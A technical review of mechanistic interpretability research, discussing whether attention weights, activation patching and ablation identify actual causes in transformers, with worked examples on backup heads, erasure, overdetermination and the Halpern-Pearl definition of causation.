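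This shows that these attention values can control the answer. Whether they caused the original answer depends on which alternative values we allow. Ortu and colleagues multiplied the weights after the softmax step, so the weights no longer added up to 1. Any weight that began above 0.2 ended above 1, which softmax can't produce. If we allow such values, then wherever the change turned "Google" into "Apple", the weakness of the heads' original attention was an actual cause of the answer "Google". The experiment doesn't show whether it was a cause if we allow only values that softmax can produce.

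### Networks trained on data with a known causal graph

When researchers simulate the data, they know which variables affect which and can compare attention weights with the true causal graph. This tests whether attention reflects the causes in the data rather than the causes of the network's output.

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers to forecast simulated systems of 10 to 50 variables that change over time, in which each variable had about three causes. They prove that a perfect forecaster contains the true graph. Variable j affects variable i after a delay of ℓ steps exactly when

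E[ ( ∂ log p(xᵢ,ₜ | past) / ∂xⱼ,ₜ₋ℓ )² ] > 0

Here p is the probability of i's next value given the past, and E is the average over the data. So j is a cause of i if small changes in j's past value alter the forecast for i at least some of the time. The proof assumes that causes always act with a delay, that the forecaster's input goes back far enough, that no hidden variable creates a misleading dependence, and that effects never cancel out exactly.

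In practice, Wang and colleagues estimated these quantities with a gradient-based method, then kept the highest-scoring candidates for each variable. They also tried reading the graph from attention. In one-layer transformers, attention gave a fairly accurate graph that agreed well with the gradient method. In four-layer transformers, attention revealed little about the graph. But the gradient method recovered more accurate graphs of the harder systems from these deeper networks, which indicates that they had learned those systems better.

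They attribute this to the way each layer mixes information from different inputs, as in the transformer behind CoDA. They checked the gradient scores by shifting each input by one standard deviation and measuring the average change in the forecast. The two measures correlated strongly, especially in linear systems. But both average over many moments, so they identify what tends to affect a variable, not what caused its value on one occasion.

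Attention can remain informative in deep transformers. TabPFN is a transformer that takes in a whole table, including rows with known answers, and predicts the missing answers without further training. Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, examined a version with 12 layers and six attention heads per layer. They generated tables from 300 random linear causal models with 5 to 12 variables and 300 nonlinear ones. They measured how well attention from the target, the column being predicted, separated its direct causes from the other columns.

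The table gives the ROC AUC for the linear models, averaged over heads, with layers numbered from 0. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Layer | Predicting a category | Predicting a number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 11 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Attention became informative about direct causes at layer 4 and distinguished them almost perfectly by layer 10. By the last layer, direct causes received an average weight of 0.276, compared with 0.076 for the other columns, including indirect causes. In layer 1, when the network was predicting a number, a direct cause usually received less attention than a column that was not one. Using layer 1 or averaging over all layers would give much worse results than using layer 10. The nonlinear models showed a similar pattern.

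The weights again did not indicate whether a cause raised or lowered the target. In the last layer, the average weight was 0.282 for causes that raised it and 0.272 for causes that lowered it.

For causal relations among the other columns, single heads did little better than chance, averaging 0.512 and 0.520 in the two kinds of task. Li and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the weights of all six heads together, and it scored between 0.60 and 0.68, so some causal information was spread across the heads. But training the classifier required the true graph, so no one could use this method on a table whose causes are unknown. For the target's own causes, the best single head was already slightly better than the average of all six.

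Predictive usefulness explains these results more simply than knowledge of causes does. The target always came last in the causal order, so none of the other columns was an effect of it, and its direct causes were the only columns needed to predict it. In a medical table, by contrast, a symptom can be an excellent predictor of a disease without causing it. Li and colleagues' experiment could not show whether TabPFN would attend less to a symptom than to a cause. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern without a causal graph. In a table with two informative columns and many random ones, attention was concentrated on the informative pair by the last layer.

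Li and colleagues also intervened on the attention by adding a bonus to the target's attention scores for columns that a causal graph marked as relevant. When the test data came from a changed version of the system, this raised ROC AUC by 0.011, while using a random graph gave no gain. The target's attention therefore affects the output, but strengthening it doesn't test whether the original attention weights identified the causes of the original prediction.

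### Comparing attention with patching and ablation

Where no true graph is available, researchers can only compare attention with another proxy. If the two disagree, either could be wrong.

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained small transformers to predict whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 or rank 1 from 128 numbers, a₁ to a₁₂₈. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. If its rank is 0, it has only finitely many solutions where x and y are both fractions or whole numbers, and if its rank is 1, it has infinitely many. For a prime p, a_p depends on how many solutions the equation has modulo p. The numbers at prime positions determine all the others.

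Konda trained 50 networks, each with two layers of four heads, which classified about 99% of curves correctly. A special token collected information from the 128 positions. In 198 of the 200 first-layer heads, this token gave more of its attention to prime positions than to composite ones, as the mathematics would suggest.

Konda then used activation patching on one representative network. For each of 200 pairs of curves, Konda copied the activation at one position from the run on the rank-0 curve into the run on the rank-1 curve. The effect is the share of the gap between the two original outputs that the patch closed. The table compares this effect with the attention from one first-layer head.

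| Position | Patching effect | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 17 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention from this head, while position 11 received the most attention but had little effect. The two measures agree about position 13. They also roughly agree about the kind of position that matters. Seven of the ten positions with the largest effects are prime, compared with only 31 of all 128 positions. Konda concludes that attention correctly shows that primes matter but not which ones.

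The choice of head could partly explain the mismatch at position 31, because one of the other seven heads may have attended to it. This explanation does not apply to position 11, which Konda reports as one of the two most attended positions across all layers.

Patching may itself underestimate the effect of position 11. If m and n have no common factor, then a_mn = a_m × a_n, so a₂₂ = a₂ × a₁₁. Copying in a new value at position 11 leaves the values at position 22 and nine other multiples of 11 unchanged. The result is usually a sequence that no elliptic curve has, and the network might still recover the old a₁₁ from the multiples. Position 31 has only three larger multiples within the first 128 positions. This can't be the whole explanation, because position 13 has eight and still shows a large effect.

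Konda's analysis of single neurons also suggests that a₁₁ matters. Three of the five neurons that best detect rank 0 weight the primes almost exactly in proportion to (log p)/p, as in a formula that mathematicians already used to estimate rank. This gives a₁₁ about twice the weight of a₃₁. The values of aₚ tend to be larger in magnitude for larger primes, which reduces the advantage of a₁₁ to about 17%. This evidence supports the attention ranking, which put position 11 above position 31, and suggests that patching was misleading.

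Neither measure evaluates groups of positions. Even the largest patching effect closed only 3.4% of the gap, so a single position would rarely determine the rank the network outputs. As in the election won by 17 votes to 2, the actual causes of one classification are probably sets of positions that would reverse it if changed together.

Two studies of TabPFN show that the result can also depend on the type of intervention. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examined attention between the table's rows instead of its columns. At layer 9, nearly all the attention went to a handful of the rows with known answers. The researchers took a vote over those rows' answers, weighted by attention. The vote's correlation with the network's predicted probabilities averaged 0.89, falling from 0.93 with two categories to 0.80 with ten.

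One study replaced the attention weights with equal ones and concluded from the result that the original pattern was necessary. Jain and Wallace found the reverse in their models. But this result concerns the pattern as a whole. If 20 similar rows all have the same answer, removing the most attended one may leave the prediction unchanged, so a high weight does not make that row a but-for cause.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compared ablation, patching and attention in a newer version of the network, using two artificial datasets. Ablating the same head had the largest effect on both. This head's attention was most concentrated in layers that the study describes as consistent with the patching results, but the ablation results point to different layers.

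| Dataset | Largest ablation effect | Patching and concentrated attention |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | layer 0 | layer 6 |
| Pairwise-50 | layer 16 | layer 13 |

Attention therefore agreed with patching but not with ablation, on the same head and the same data. If a researcher had used only one of these interventions, their conclusion about whether attention was a good guide to where the head mattered would have depended on which one they chose.

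### Learning how much to trust each head

Averaging attention weights over all heads can hide the informative ones. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, answered a question about an American football player's shortest field goal. One head attended to the distances of the player's three field goals, which the answer mentioned. Two others attended to apparently unrelated parts of the text.

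Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each head from the effects of ablation. The score of a source i, which may be a word or a sentence, is

score(i) = Σ_h θ_h A_h(i)

A_h(i) is the attention that head h gives to source i, averaged over the words of the response, and θ_h is the head's coefficient. To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 more times on each of 2,000 examples. In each run, they hid a random subset of the sources, half of them on average, by blocking all attention to them. They chose the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining sources would predict how likely the model still was to give its original response.

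This takes 64,000 runs, but only once for each model. Afterwards, scoring a new response takes less than half as long as running the model again. The alternative, fitting a separate set of scores to each response, takes at least 32 extra runs every time.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the five highest-scoring sources and measuring how much less likely the response became. They also hid random sets of sources and checked whether the scores predicted which sets would matter most. On both tests, AT2 did about as well as fitting each response separately, and consistently better than gradients or average attention. It did well even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from general examples worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

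Attention weights in these models therefore contain enough information to predict the effects of ablation, once ablation has shown which heads to rely on. AT2's coefficients can be negative, so it could in principle subtract the attention of heads like the two in GPT-2 that make the word they attend to less likely. But each head has only one coefficient, so the method can't represent a head that makes some words more likely and others less likely.

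AT2 also has the same limits as the ablations it learns from. Suppose a model can answer a question from either of two passages, A and B. Removing only one passage would show no effect for either, but random ablation, which here keeps each passage with probability 1/2, detects both. The model can always answer when A is present, and it can answer half the time when A is missing, because B is still present in half of those cases. The average effect of A is therefore 1/2, as is that of B.

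Suppose instead that the model needs both passages. It then gives the answer half the time when A is present and never when A is missing. Each passage again has an average effect of 1/2, so the scores are the same in both cases, although under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition the passages are a joint cause in the first case and two separate causes in the second. Scores also shrink when more passages contain the same information. If any one of ten passages is enough, each has an average effect of only 1/512, because it matters only when the other nine are all missing. Even a method that predicted these effects perfectly could therefore make all ten passages look nearly irrelevant to the answer.

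The choice of intervention also matters when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. *Thought Anchors* (2025) compares three ways to find the steps that matter: resampling a step, reading attention from selected heads, and blocking attention to a step. Resampling and blocking can give different results even if both work perfectly. Suppose a model works out in step 3 that a number is even, repeats this in step 7, and then uses it in the answer. If we block attention to step 3 but keep the rest of the text, the answer can still draw on step 7, so step 3 seems not to matter. If we replace step 3 with a different step and let the model continue from there, step 7 may change, and so may the answer.

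Conversely, blocking attention to step 3 could reveal that the original answer depended on it, even when resampling the step shows no effect. If the resampled step contains an error, the model may correct it later and reach the same answer by another route, much as Billy throws only if Suzy doesn't. Blocking attention while keeping the later steps as they were written prevents this correction, so holding those steps fixed works like a contingency.

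## Redundant, backup and upstream components in language models

Most experiments on a language model's internals change one component at a time and measure the effect on the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this procedure predictably misses some causes. Removing one of two components may change nothing because either is enough to produce the output (overdetermination) or because the second takes over when the first is removed (preemption). A component can also strongly affect a later component without visibly affecting the output. Researchers have found backup components in many language models, but there is less evidence of true overdetermination.

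### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known backups come from a study of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. In a typical sentence, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that the model scores the right name above the other in 99.3% of such sentences. They measured performance by the margin, the right name's score minus the other's, which averaged 3.56. They traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Three of the 26, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

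They disabled all three name movers at once to check whether they had overlooked any others, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing other names. The margin fell by only 5%, because other heads now copied the name. They selected the eight most influential of these heads and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two tended to copy the wrong one.

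Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with spare components. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, propose a different explanation. An earlier part of the network may write a signal that a name is needed, and the first head to respond copies the name and cancels the signal. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal persists and a later head responds, just as Billy throws only if Suzy does not. When they gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups copied the name too, which supports this explanation. They still consider it speculative. They also had the impression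 that heads with very basic jobs, such as attending to the previous word, have no such backups.

### Freezing the backup

Suppose a head H adds 4 units to the score for the right answer and its backup B adds nothing, but B adds 3 units if an experimenter removes H. Suppose also that the model answers correctly whenever the total, T = H + B, is above 2.

| Experiment | H | B | T | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
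| Original run | 4 | 0 | 4 | right |
| Remove H | 0 | 3 | 3 | right |
| Remove H and hold B at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | wrong |

Ablating H alone has an effect of 1. If the experimenter also holds the backup, B, at its actual output, the effect is 4. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition allows this freezing as a contingency, just as it allows holding "Billy's rock hits" at 0 while changing Suzy's throw. H is therefore an actual cause of the right answer, though not a but-for cause. B is not a cause, because its only other value, 3, would have raised the score.

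Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The margin on their sentences started at 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered it to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Also freezing the backups at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57, to about 1.72. The measured effect of the name movers was therefore 0.85 with the backups frozen, three times the 0.28 measured without freezing them.

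Even so, the average margin stayed well above zero, so the model would still have preferred "Mary" in a typical sentence. The experiment shows that the name movers contribute more than ablation suggests. To show that they were an actual cause of the answer itself, an experimenter would need a contingency that reverses the preference. Freezing eight heads is probably not enough, since the backups had added 1.11 and freezing them removed only about half of that. Other parts of the network presumably made up the rest.

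Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the main component in a case of preemption and miss only the backup. This is true in the worked example because B replaces only 3 of the 4 units. If B supplied all 4, removing H would change nothing, and ablation would miss H as well, as the but-for test misses Suzy's throw.

GPT-2 small comes close to this extreme. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports the margin for all 1,024 combinations of ten heads switched on or off. Two of the three name movers seemed to matter very little when heads were examined one at a time, and their importance appeared only in combination with other heads. Wang and colleagues had found the name movers by path patching, which already includes a contingency because it prevents other heads from reacting when it changes what a head sends directly to the output.

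Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain the problem in general terms. Activation patching is supposed to measure the effect that passes through one component, but the result also includes an interaction, the part of the effect that depends on the state of other components. In the worked example, the measured effect of 1 is H's own effect of 4 plus an interaction of −3. They show that in GPT-2 small's name circuit, interactions make some components invisible and make others look more important than they are.

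By the modified definition, it is an error to overlook H but not to overlook a fully dormant backup, just as it is not an error to leave out Billy's throw. However, someone who wants to predict how the model will behave after damage or an edit to its weights needs to know about the backup.

Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring each head's effect in the intact network and again with the name movers removed, then ranking heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead removed other trios of heads whose loss did similar damage, accuracy fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing, so the result depended on removing the right heads. The method takes only about two runs per candidate for each sentence, but the experimenter must already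 know which heads are the main ones.

### Compensation without a backup

If ablating a component causes no loss in performance, a backup component has not necessarily taken over. McGrath and colleagues replaced whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as one asking which sport an athlete plays. They compared the total effect, which ablation measures while everything downstream is free to respond, with the direct effect, which they measured by resetting every other component to its value in the original run. The contingency for the direct effect therefore contains the rest of the network.

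When the contribution of an attention layer in the middle of the model was removed, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. Some of this came from later attention layers, which contributed more than before. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. In the intact model, these layers partly cancelled what the attention layers had written, and they cancelled less after the removal. Rushing and Nanda call this reduced cancellation anti-erasure.

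Anti-erasure can produce the same measurements as a backup. Suppose H again contributes 4, and a later component E responds to H by subtracting 3, so the total is 1. Removing H also removes the subtraction, so the total falls to 0, a change of 1. Removing H while freezing E at −3 lowers the total to −3, a change of 4. These are the same changes as in the backup example, but here no component replaces H. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring the later component's contribution, which rises from 0 to 3 for a backup and from −3 to 0 for an eraser when H is removed.

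Freezing an eraser also puts the network in a strange state, in which it subtracts something that is no longer there. McGrath and colleagues give a simple model of complete erasure:

y = x + f, where f = −x

Whatever x is, y is 0. But when x is actually 3 and f is −3, setting x to 0 while holding f fixed changes y to −3. The modified definition therefore counts x as a cause of y being 0, which is hard to accept because y would have been 0 anyway. This case closely resembles that of the switch that sends current down one of two circuits to the same light.

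McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the one that acts in the intact network or the one that compensates after ablation, and suggest that Halpern's account of actual causation might help. The account does help with backups, because it identifies the original component as the cause. For erasers, it leads to a conclusion that most people would reject, unless something like normality rules out the frozen state.

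Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. In their illustration, a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. They found this repair in several model families, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. Sometimes it overshot, and removing a head that had been helping improved the model's prediction.

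Part of the repair is purely arithmetical. Before computing its final scores, a transformer divides its vector by a number S that grows with the vector's size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually shrinks the vector, so the network divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything left counts for more. The change in a word's score is

change = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect)

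Suppose the score is 20, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.02 × 20 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.11. The score drops by 0.11 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its behaviour. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they describe as a rough indication. Rescaling is not the main explanation in GPT-2 small's name circuit, where the known backups retained about 80% of their growth in importance when Gong and colleagues kept the divisor fixed.

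Newer models have more erasure in ordinary use. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add in seven model families. In five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. Cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones, averaged about −0.2 between neighbouring layers' vectors and went as low as −0.4. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other.

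When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. In the OLMo models they followed through training, this pattern was absent at first and grew stronger over time. It does not occur in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. Much of the research on compensation comes from GPT-2, so it may understate how often a frozen later layer would still be cancelling a contribution that the experimenter has removed.

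Gong and colleagues also looked for compensation in eight models outside the GPT-2 family. They started with a known set of induction heads, which continue repeated text, and added the heads their method selected. These additions improved the account of the model's behaviour more than random heads did in all eight models, but more than the next strongest induction heads did in only five. Across twelve tests, the average rank correlation between a head's growth in importance and its measured share of the repair was 0.12. Looking for growth in importance seems to find real backups when they are distinct, as in GPT-2 small, but it is a weak guide elsewhere.

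Removing a model's main attention heads harms some models much more than others. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of a model's ability to continue repeated text. The smallest loss was in GPT-2 large, which has 720 heads. Its other heads may have started compensating when the five were removed, or they may have been doing the same work all along, and the size of the loss isn't enough to tell which.

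### When either of two heads is enough

Preemption and overdetermination require different experiments. Suppose heads A and B both have the value 1 in the original run and 0 in a contrasting run. The table gives the change in output for each experiment under three ways the output could combine these values.

| Output | Remove one head | Remove both | Insert one where both are off | Cause of the original output |
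|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ∨ B | 0 | 1 | 1 | the pair |
| A ∧ B | 1 | 1 | 0 | each head |
| A + B | 1 | 2 | 1 | each head |

When either of two heads is enough to produce the output (an OR relationship), removing one doesn't change the output, even if the experimenter freezes the other, because the other was already active. Removing both shows that they jointly cause the output. Inserting one head's activation into a different run also reveals that head's effect, but only shows what it could do in that run.

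Mueller points out that backup components are easier to look for than components in an OR relationship. After finding the main component, an experimenter can remove it and see which others now matter. In an OR relationship, neither component stands out when removed alone, so the experimenter has to test groups of components. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 trios, and a larger group may be needed. Mueller therefore recommends using insertion as well as removal.

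Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned this recommendation into a way of sorting edges, the links by which one component's output reaches another. For each task, they listed the edges that matter when researchers copy activations from a contrasting run into the original, which amounts to removal. They made a second list of the edges that matter when researchers copy in the opposite direction, which amounts to insertion. An edge found only by removal belongs to an AND, an edge found only by insertion belongs to an OR, and an edge on both lists is additive.

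A check on GPT-2 small's name task involved removing one or two edges leading into the same component, 30 times for each component. For AND edges, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, and for additive edges, the second removal greatly increased the damage. The OR edges into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, such as several heads that all copy names. The AND edges typically came from heads with different functions.

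The labels depend on the lengths of the lists. If the removal list has 500 edges and the insertion list has 200, at least 300 edges will count as AND regardless of the network. Chen and colleagues made the lists roughly equal for this reason. Even so, one search method found similar numbers of all three types and another found far more additive edges, so the proportions depend on the search method as well as the model.

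The two lists can also help separate OR from preemption. In a true OR, inserting either head's recorded output into a contrasting run has a large effect. In the earlier example, inserting H's output of 4 would have a large effect, but inserting the backup's recorded output of 0 would have none. H's results alone would look like those of a head in an OR, because removing H had a small effect and inserting its output would have a large one.

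Sometimes the distinction depends only on what the experimenter treats as a variable. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on single components in the intact network can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their proof uses an output of the form

q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 while the main component works and b, the backup's activation, is also 1. While q is 1, b has no effect on the output, and even the slope with respect to b is 0, just as for a component with no role at all. If q becomes 0, b decides the output. This formula is also the arithmetic version of q ∨ b. In the proof, the backup's activation is 1 from the start and only its influence is dormant, so holding it at 1 would leave the output unchanged. By the modified definition, q and b are a joint cause. If the experimenter adds a variable for the backup's contribution, (1 − q)b, and holds that at its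 actual value of 0, q becomes a cause by itself. Freezing a backup head works only if the head's own output changes when the main head fails, as it did in GPT-2 small.

### Has anyone found overdetermination in a language model?

In 2024, Mueller acknowledged that nobody had shown true overdetermination in a large language model. Networks contain many components with similar effects, but each usually adds a measurable amount, in which case removing them one at a time finds them all. Better evidence of overdetermination has appeared since, mostly from small models.

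Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained transformers to reverse or sort sequences. Removing a group of early components together did 14 times the total damage of removing each one separately, which is close to the OR pattern. The ratio would be 1 in the additive pattern and one half for two heads in an AND.

In GPT-2 small's name task, Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. This is mainly evidence of preemption, since most of the backups' contribution appeared only after the name movers were removed. An earlier part of the same circuit is a better candidate for overdetermination. To avoid answering "John", the model has to detect that "John" occurs twice. Wang and colleagues describe two kinds of head that both signal this in the intact model: duplicate-token heads,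 which attend to the earlier "John", and induction heads, which attend to the word after it. Among the combinations in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, these two kinds of head had the highest redundancy, at 0.226, and no synergy, which suggests that either kind can stand in for the other.

Wang and colleagues also ran a test that detects missing alternatives of any kind. If their 26 heads were the complete circuit, removing some of them should affect the circuit and the full model equally. The effects were nearly equal for sets of heads chosen at random or by function. But when they searched for the sets with the largest differences, they found some for which the circuit's margin and the full model's margin differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. They could not interpret most of these sets, which mixed heads with different functions.

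In more recent work, some researchers use "redundancy" for the opposite pattern. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), calls two heads strongly redundant and describes them as backups for each other because removing both did only 0.235 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined. If the heads were backups, removing both should do more damage than that sum, since neither would be left to compensate. A ratio below one half means that removing both did less damage than removing the more important head alone. Removing the other head as well must have undone some of that damage, which suggests that the heads work against each other.

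*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses the word in the same way for AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model. Removing a group of attention heads and a group of feed-forward components together did about 76% as much damage as the total from removing each group separately. Two parts of one chain would behave like this, because breaking the chain in a second place adds little damage.

The evidence for OR-like structure is therefore reasonable in small transformers and GPT-2 small, but much weaker in models with billions of parameters. Most of these figures are also averages over many prompts, whereas overdetermination concerns a single output. To establish it, an experimenter would need a prompt on which both components are active and the answer changes only when both are removed. The experimenter would also have to check that neither component changes its output when the other is removed,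 since otherwise the case could be preemption.

### Why dependence can stop partway along a chain

The third problem concerns components that act through others. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have been in no danger. Dependence is not transitive, because it can hold at each link in a chain without holding between the two ends.

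The modified definition handles this case well. Let R be the boulder, D the ducking and L the hiker's survival, with D = R and L = ¬R ∨ D. All three variables are actually 1. If we set R to 0, L stays at 1, whether D follows its equation or we hold it at 1. The boulder is therefore not a cause of survival, though the ducking is.

Mueller cites two conditions from Halpern that together guarantee that dependence passes from A through B to C. Each value of B must result from some value of A, and every causal path from A to C must go through B. The boulder example violates the second condition because the boulder can kill the hiker directly. A neuron in a network usually affects the output through a vast number of paths, and later neurons usually take input from many others, so Mueller expects both conditions to fail in most cases.

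Mueller suggests an exception for the whole vector that one layer passes to the next, since all information has to go through it. This vector meets only the second condition. It fails the first because one neuron cannot give it every possible value. If the neuron changes only the first number in the vector and the output depends only on the second number, the output does not depend on the neuron, even though the vector depends on the neuron and the output depends on the vector.

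Experimenters who consider only effects on the output can miss part of a mechanism, as a case study shows. Samuel Marks and colleagues had earlier examined how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list, for example by predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. They split the model's activations into features, directions that are often easier to interpret than single neurons, and kept those whose removal affected the prediction. The resulting circuit combined two mechanisms, one that copied elements from earlier lists and one that produced the next item in a sequence. The second seemed to begin with a feature in layer 3 that had no incoming connections, so the circuit did not show how the model recognised a sequence.

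Mueller repeated the analysis with the same method but a different outcome. Instead of asking what affected the prediction, the new analysis asked what affected the layer-3 feature. It found a chain of earlier features:

- in layer 0, features for particular numbers;
- in layer 1, features for runs of numbers in any order;
- in layer 2, features for increasing runs.

A parallel chain started with a feature for all commas and narrowed to commas in lists of numbers. Together, the two chains showed that the layer-3 feature responds mainly to numerical sequences, which the original circuit had left unclear. The search also found features for numbers inside citations, probably because the test data contained many of them. Including every local dependence would add many such details, so Mueller recommends using more varied data to filter them out.

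The prediction may still have depended on the earlier features, but too weakly for them to meet the circuit's threshold. Suppose removing one feature halves the activation of the next, and switching off the second feature completely would lower the score by 0.1. If effects are proportional, removing the first feature lowers the score by 0.05. With a threshold of 0.08, the circuit includes the second feature and leaves out the first, although the output depends on both.

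Under the modified definition, the original analysis and Mueller's concern different outcomes, so they can identify different causes without either being wrong. A feature that helped produce the layer-3 activation is a cause of that activation. Showing that it was also a cause of the answer "4" requires a change in the answer.

### Do the missed causes matter?

Mueller argues that missing a few causes matters even when there are many to search, because the missed ones are not a random sample. If models store some kinds of information redundantly and others not, single-component experiments will consistently miss the redundant kind. The OR edges in GPT-2 small support this argument, because they came mostly from groups of heads that share a function, and an experimenter who removes one head at a time could overlook the whole function.

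Another objection is that these puzzles concern events that either happen or don't, whereas effects in a network come in degrees, so a partly redundant component will have a small effect rather than none. Mueller answers that the difficulty remains, because a strong effect on one component, followed by a strong effect of that component on the output, can still produce almost no overall effect. Researchers also usually turn degrees back into a yes-or-no answer by keeping only the components above a chosen threshold.

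Rushing and Nanda are somewhat more reassuring about backups, noting that a few components matter far more than the rest, so partial repair rarely hides the most important ones. Suppose the rest of the network makes up for 70% of a head's contribution when that head is removed. A head that contributes 10 units still shows an effect of 3, well above that of a head that contributes 1 unit and has no backup. But repair can hide components in the middle of the ranking. A head that contributes 2 units shows an effect of only 0.6, so an experimenter using a threshold of 0.8 would discard it and keep the 1-unit head.

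## Choosing attention heads by ablation and patching

Two heads can matter together when neither matters much alone, so researchers sometimes score sets of heads. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing four heads together cut a model's accuracy on a test from 84% to 15%, while removing any one of them left it at 60% or more. Large models have too many sets to test them all, so Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, search for small sets with a rule that combines ablation and activation patching. Parts of their rule resemble parts of the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, which makes it a good case for examining what such a search preserves of that definition.

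### Prompts that differ in a count

Li and colleagues gave Pythia-410M, a language model with 384 attention heads, a list of 250 letters followed by "Choose one word: various or successful". The first 200 letters are Bs and Cs, and the last 50 are all As. Neither word is correct, but the letters affect which one the model prefers. The measure of preference is the logit difference

y = ℓ(various) − ℓ(successful)

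where ℓ is the score, or logit, that the model gives a word before it turns scores into probabilities. If we ignore all other words, y is the natural logarithm of the odds of "various" against "successful".

The count effect, Δ, is the average of y with 150 Bs minus its average with 50 Bs. Li and colleagues measured it with the Bs first, with the Cs first, with the two letters alternating until one ran out, and in random order. It was smallest with the Bs first, at 0.24, which multiplies the odds of "various" by about 1.3, and largest in random order, at 3.18, which multiplies them by about 24. Adding Bs also changes which positions hold Bs, so these effects don't show that the model is counting.

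### Scoring a set by removal and recovery

The first score, shrink, measures how much of the count effect disappears when the experimenter sets the outputs of the chosen heads to zero:

shrink = 1 − |Δ_ablated| / |Δ|

The second, match, comes from patching. The experimenter replaces the heads' outputs with their average over prompts with the other count, and measures how far y moves in the expected direction. If that movement is Γ, then

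match = 1 − |Δ − Γ| / |Δ|

Suppose y is 3 when the prompt has 150 Bs and 1 when it has 50, so Δ is 2. If zeroing the heads changes these values to 2.2 and 2.0, the remaining effect is 0.2 and shrink is 0.9. If patching the heads' outputs from the 150-B prompt into the 50-B prompt raises y from 1 to 2.8, match is also 0.9. If patching raises y to 4, it overshoots 3, and match is 0.5. Li and colleagues patch in both directions and average the two results.

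Researchers use patching as well as ablation because ablation can damage a model in ways that have little to do with the behaviour under study. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal harmed a word-copying task far more than removing random heads did. But removing the five heads also harmed arithmetic, and the extra harm to copying compared with arithmetic was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078). The evidence was weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

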